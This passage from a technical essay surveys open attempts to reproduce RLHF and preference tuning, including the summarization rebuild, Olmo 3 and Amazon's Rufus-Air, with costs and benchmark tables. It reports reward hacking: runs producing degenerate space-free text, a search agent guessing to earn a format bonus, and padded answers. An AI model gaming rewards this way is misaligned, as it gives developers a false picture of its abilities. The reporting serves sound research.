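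A person can correct some of this. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) checked several ways of labeling pairs against a set of human-verified labels. AI alone matched 63% to 75% of them, people working without AI tools matched 76% to 81%, and AI guided by people and similar past examples matched 84% to 93%. The verified labels may favor the combined method if people made them in a similar way, but the result fits other research. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert cites studies in which the best mix sent the hard comparisons to people and most of the rest to AI. According to *RLTHF* (2025), that division makes sense because the pairs that confuse an AI judge are often the most important ones for adapting a model to a specialized task.

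AI feedback can be easier to reproduce than human feedback. Anyone can rerun an open-weight judge if the developer publishes its exact version, instructions, answer order and reply format, whereas a researcher can't rehire the annotators Meta used in 2023. A judge that runs on a company's servers, however, may be unavailable within a year. Leading companies also still buy human comparisons and treat them as a competitive advantage, so outsiders who use AI feedback can't assume they are repeating what those companies do.

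## Attempts to rebuild tuned models in the open

Several groups have tried to repeat preference tuning with the data, money and documentation available to outsiders. The earliest attempt described here covered a single task, while the latest, from September 2026, covers a full assistant that can write code and search the web.

### One task from scratch

In 2020 OpenAI used RLHF to train models that summarize Reddit posts. It released the human comparisons, its code and one tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters, so this work is much easier to check than InstructGPT. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) describe rebuilding the whole process. They chose summarization because short outputs make training faster and because a bad summary is easier to recognize than a fault in 800 lines of generated code.

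They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 117,000 reference summaries, trained reward models on about 93,000 of OpenAI's comparisons, and then ran PPO for a million sampled summaries. They ran the whole process four times, changing only the random seed.

The rebuild largely worked. Larger models did better at every stage, as OpenAI had found. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries over the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The two larger sizes also beat OpenAI's released model, though it was smaller than both. PPO made the summaries longer, which alone may have raised their scores, but the PPO models still beat the SFT models on summaries of similar length.

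Huang and colleagues list 25 implementation details, some of which can make a training run fail. One affects whether a model learns to stop writing. Training texts in a batch must have equal length, so programmers pad the short ones with a filler symbol, and many reuse the symbol that marks the end of a text. Because training ignores filler, it then ignores the end marker too, and the model never learns to stop. The reward model gives a meaningful score only at the end marker, so an unfinished summary has no valid reward. The researchers gave such summaries a fixed score of −1. They suspect OpenAI did the same, based on how its released model behaves.

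Researchers trying to rebuild OpenAI's tuned model needed its code as well as its paper. The paper gave the wrong formula for the reward model's starting weights, and they found the right one in the code.

Two of the runs with the smallest model failed. They reached a higher RLHF objective than the other runs, even after the KL penalty, but the judge preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. The models had learned to write long strings of words without spaces. A group that could do only one run might have concluded that the method doesn't work if that run failed this way, or that it is reliable if it didn't.

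### Tülu 3 and OLMo 2

The Allen Institute for AI moved from a single task to general assistants. With Tülu 3, released in November 2024, it tried to beat Meta's post-training of Llama 3 with a simpler recipe of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the Interconnects conversation, Lambert said the recipe was simpler partly because the institute could not divide the work among as many teams as Meta. Tülu 3's comparisons came from an AI judge that ranked answers from a varied pool of other models.

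The recipe worked on another base model with little trouble. Asked how the institute got from Tülu 3 to OLMo 2 in about a month, Lambert answered, "We just applied the recipe." *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the tuned models were competitive with open-weight models of similar size and with some proprietary ones, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had been Llama 2-Chat's main rival in 2023, so a fully open model had reached roughly that level on standard tests within about a year and a half.

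### Olmo 3

For Olmo 3, the institute released weights, training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the computing cost of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at $2.75 million, assuming $2 an hour for each of 1,024 GPUs over 56 days. Post-training took about nine of those days, including the search for good settings. The figure leaves out salaries and the experiments on smaller models that produced the recipe.

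The released checkpoints show what each stage contributed. The last column shows Olmo 3.1, which had another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs.

| Test, 32B Think model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Longer reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition math | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval, exact instructions | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
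| AlpacaEval 2, chat answers rated by AI | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

DPO raised the chat score by 9.5 points, but reinforcement learning then reversed the entire gain. The large gain in safety late in training is harder to explain, because the reinforcement learning data had no separate safety category.

Outsiders can check the developers' safety scores because they have the checkpoints. The developers' score for the 7-billion-parameter Think model rose from 65.8 to 67.7 with DPO. But Latif and colleagues tested the same training stages on other sets of harmful requests and found that DPO led to more unsafe answers.

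Ettinger and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model with and without the DPO stage, a comparison most developers omit. The average score over ten tests was 70.1 after SFT alone, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added, and 74.1 with both. DPO therefore added two to three points, although each figure comes from a single run.

This gain had little to do with human preferences, since each of the 200,000 pairs ranked an answer by Qwen3 32B above one by the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. The stage mostly improved math and programming. Fine-tuning an SFT checkpoint on the preferred answers alone lowered its average from 70.3 to 64.5, but training it on the contrast between those answers and the worse ones raised the average to 72.9.

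In Olmo 3 Think's SFT data, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Qwen, wrote most of the answers for math, programming and following exact instructions. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers for general chat and for nearly 90,000 safety prompts, so Olmo 3 Think first learned how to respond to dangerous requests by imitating DeepSeek's model. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote tests for checking code and reworded some of the prompts for reinforcement learning. Qwen3 32B graded the open-ended answers during reinforcement learning.

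Some of the borrowed material showed where it came from. The institute removed answers that named other developers, as well as reasoning that contained too many Chinese characters or showed signs of Chinese political values. These traits are easy to recognize, but a slight tendency to agree with the user would be much harder to find among more than two million examples.

The developers repeated the reinforcement learning stage for their 7-billion-parameter model. The first run took about 15 days, and the second, on improved software, reached similar performance in six. Outside the original team, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reused the recipe's SFT stage with 2.1 million examples and its DPO stage with 150,000 pairs, but left out reinforcement learning. *Represented but misread* (2026) used the stage checkpoints of OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 to follow changes through post-training, much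 as Karouzos and colleagues did when they measured diversity.

### Rufus-Air

The recipe closest to current industrial practice comes from Amazon. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. Z.ai had released its own tuned version, GLM-4.5-Air, so Amazon could compare its post-training with Z.ai's on the same base.

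The first of eight stages was SFT on 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets. Amazon hired no annotators and generated no new answers for this stage. Training ran on 512 GPUs for about 13 days, or roughly 160,000 GPU-hours. This would cost about $320,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, the rate Ettinger and colleagues assume for a somewhat older chip.

A repeat could use less compute. Amazon made three passes through the data, each taking about 54,000 GPU-hours. Test scores stopped improving during the first pass, and the later stages started from a checkpoint partway through the second.

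The SFT model already outscored Z.ai's finished release on four of five tests. It scored 57.8% against 33.6% on IFBench, a test of unusual formatting instructions, and trailed only on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Seven reinforcement learning stages followed, each starting from the previous stage's model.

| Stage | Source of the reward | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
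| Reasoning | Known answers | GPQA | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Coding | Program tests | LiveCodeBench | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Instruction following | Code checks and an AI judge | Multi-challenge | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| General agent | Final state of a simulated service | Tau2-Retail | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| Coding agent | Program tests | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Search agent | AI judge | BrowseComp | 34.2 | 37.2 |
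| RLHF | Reward model | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 83.1 | 89.1 |

Not all of these gains lasted. The finished model scored 65.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, the same as before the coding agent stage. Amazon didn't run that test between the search stage and RLHF, so it can't tell which of them undid the gain.

Small choices mattered as much here as in 2024. In the search stage, an early reward included a bonus for answering in the required format, and the model learned to get the bonus by guessing without searching. In the instruction stage, answers became long and repetitive when the judge also gave credit for optional content.

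Another choice concerned a single division. The training method samples a group of answers to one question and turns each reward $r_i$ into a training signal by comparing it with the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ its standard deviation. Suppose one search answer out of 16 beats the rest, which all score the same. If it wins by a full point, its signal is 3.75. If it wins by 0.1, which might be nothing more than an inconsistency in the AI judge's grading, its signal is still 3.75, because $s$ shrinks in proportion. Without the division, the signals are about 0.94 and 0.09. In a paired experiment, the version without the division scored between 55.8 and 64.8 on held-out questions over the course of training, and the version with it scored between 49.7 and 58.7. Olmo 3's developers had dropped the division too.

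### Rufus-Air's preference stage

Chang and colleagues put RLHF last because a reward model is easier to exploit than a program test. A model that trains against it only at the end has less time to find its weaknesses, and no later stage builds on any bad behavior the model learns. They included RLHF because answers had grown longer through SFT and the earlier reinforcement learning without becoming much more useful, and because no earlier stage had checked final answers for harmful or incoherent content.

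Amazon took its prompts from the comparisons that Anthropic collected for its early assistant and scored answers with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public reward model. It removed records with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate answers, which left 75,815, and ignored Anthropic's record of which answers people had preferred. The reinforcement learning was mostly standard, with a penalty that lowered positive scores for answers that were too long. Amazon kept the model from iteration 29, which had trained on fewer than a third of the prompts, based on the listed batch size of 768 prompts.

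Finding suitable prompts took several failures:

- The unfiltered Anthropic prompts damaged other abilities, most visibly programming and instruction following.
- With prompts from HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The reward model had trouble scoring answers to these more complex requests.
- Instruction-following and agent prompts were unsuitable because the reward model couldn't reliably tell whether an answer met a complicated set of constraints.

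HelpSteer3 had worked well for NVIDIA, which trained a reward model on the dataset's comparisons. Amazon used only the prompts, with a reward model trained on other data. Evidently, a good preference dataset does not provide good prompts for every reward model. The dataset that worked best for Amazon had the shortest and oldest conversations.

Besides the six-point gain on hard prompts, RLHF raised the win rate on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, compared the answers with those of an early GPT-4. The other scores Amazon monitored moved by at most 1.3 points. This is one of the cleaner measurements of a preference stage in a modern pipeline, since it compares the same model immediately before and after that stage. Its main weakness is that no person judged the answers. Amazon also watched the reward model's score on the Arena-Hard prompts during training,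 so the test wasn't completely separate from development.

Creative writing was the only one of 20 tests on which Amazon's recipe did worse than that of the original developer, Z.ai. Z.ai's own tuned model scored 60.3% and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super scored 61.5%, both higher than Amazon's version. Creative writing has no correct answer to check, so it depends more on preferences than most of the other tests do. Chang and colleagues haven't tried a reward model tuned for style.

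Amazon reports no safety tests for Rufus-Air. Harmlessness was one of the stage's three stated aims, along with concise and helpful answers, but the published results cover only instruction following, open-ended requests, reasoning, programming, search and tool use. The SFT data had no safety category either. To prevent over-refusal, Amazon cut the number of examples in the instruction-following stage where the model should decline a request. That may have been sensible, but without a test nobody can tell whether it also made the model more willing to help with dangerous requests. Rufus-Air therefore provides evidence that outsiders can reproduce the usability of tuned models, but it doesn't show whether they can reproduce the safety.

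### What each attempt opened and borrowed

| | Summarization rebuild, 2024 | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, 2025 | Rufus-Air, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to outsiders | Code, weights, logs and human comparisons | Weights, data, code, logs and checkpoints from all stages | Base weights, SFT data, reward model and a detailed description |
| Borrowed | OpenAI's comparisons, with GPT-3.5 as judge | Answers from Qwen and DeepSeek models, with help from GPT-4.1 | Z.ai's base model, Skywork's reward model, and answers from DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, OpenAI and other models |
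| Newly collected human comparisons | None | None | None |
| Computing | Machines with eight GPUs | About $2.75 million for Olmo 3, including pretraining, plus 113,000 GPU-hours for version 3.1 | About 160,000 GPU-hours for SFT alone |
| Result | Same trend with size as OpenAI found | Close to Qwen3 32B on most tests | Ahead of Z.ai's tuned version on 19 of 20 tests |

Rufus-Air is less open than its description as an "open and reproducible" recipe might suggest. Z.ai hasn't published the base model's training data. Chang and colleagues list their settings, software versions and datasets in unusual detail, but they don't link to the finished weights, Amazon's modified training software or the instruction-following data they generated. Another team could follow the recipe but couldn't compare its own model with Amazon's.

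### Have open recipes closed the gap?

Results from two attempts suggest that open tuning can compete with developers' own. Amazon tuned a base model, mostly with public data, and got better results than the model's original developer had. Olmo 3.1 scored 78.1 on AIME 2025 against 70.9 for Qwen3 32B, and 83.6 against 69.0 on its own developer's safety tests, after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Qwen3 32B had written the preferred answers used to tune Olmo 3.1, so Olmo 3.1 can't be just a weaker copy, at least on these tests. Qwen3 32B stayed ahead on programming and science questions.

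These comparisons somewhat favor the open recipes. Z.ai released GLM-4.5-Air in 2025, so Amazon had about a year of newer public data and methods to draw on. Amazon also ran most of the agent tests in the same software environment it had used for training, which may have suited its own model better than the others. Scores on such tests also depend heavily on the setup. On the retail test, where an AI model plays the customer, GLM-4.5-Air scored 57.0 with one version of Claude as the customer and 80.7 with a newer one.

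Both models were also compared with other open-weight models of similar size, not with the best commercial products. Lambert said in the Interconnects conversation that Tülu 3's simple recipe probably got results close to those of the leading companies' methods in 2024, but that a three-stage recipe no longer reflects how they build reasoning models and agents. He thinks adding reasoning to the old recipe, as his team did for Olmo 3, was easier than rebuilding DeepSeek's method but limits how good the model can become. Rufus-Air's eight stages address part of this criticism. But Amazon didn't try training specialist models and merging them, as DeepSeek did for V4, and it isn't a typical outsider, since it could use 512 GPUs for two weeks.

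The more serious objection is that Rufus-Air's public datasets contain text by other models, including DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Kimi K2 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Amazon correctly reports that it used no new human annotation, which it could avoid because other companies had already paid for theirs. Like IBM's model, which learned partly from Mixtral's answers, Rufus-Air may therefore have inherited undocumented human preferences, for example about tone, caution or how to disagree with a user.

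Borrowed answers are fixed files, which helps reproducibility: another team can train on exactly the same 9 million examples years from now, as long as the hosts keep them online. Borrowing works well if the aim is a useful assistant that others can rebuild, but it carries some legal risk because the terms of one of the 17 datasets prohibit commercial use.

Training on other models' outputs is a much bigger problem for research into why tuned models behave as they do. Suppose Olmo 3 turned out to be sycophantic. Researchers could find the stage where the behavior appeared and perhaps the examples responsible, but if DeepSeek-R1 had written those examples, they couldn't tell whether the sycophancy came from DeepSeek's raters, its reward model or its base model. Open recipes that depend on other companies' models therefore solve only part of the problem that Touvron and colleagues described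 in 2023.

On balance, open recipes have come close to reproducing the results of tuning, at least for models of moderate size and on tasks with checkable answers, but they have not reproduced the process by which companies turn human judgments into a general assistant. Of the attempts described here, only that of Huang and colleagues trained its own reward model on human comparisons and carried the process through to a finished model. They did this for summaries of Reddit posts, using data released by OpenAI. Neither Amazon nor the Allen Institute reports training a version of its model without borrowed answers, so it is unknown how good an assistant either could have built without them.
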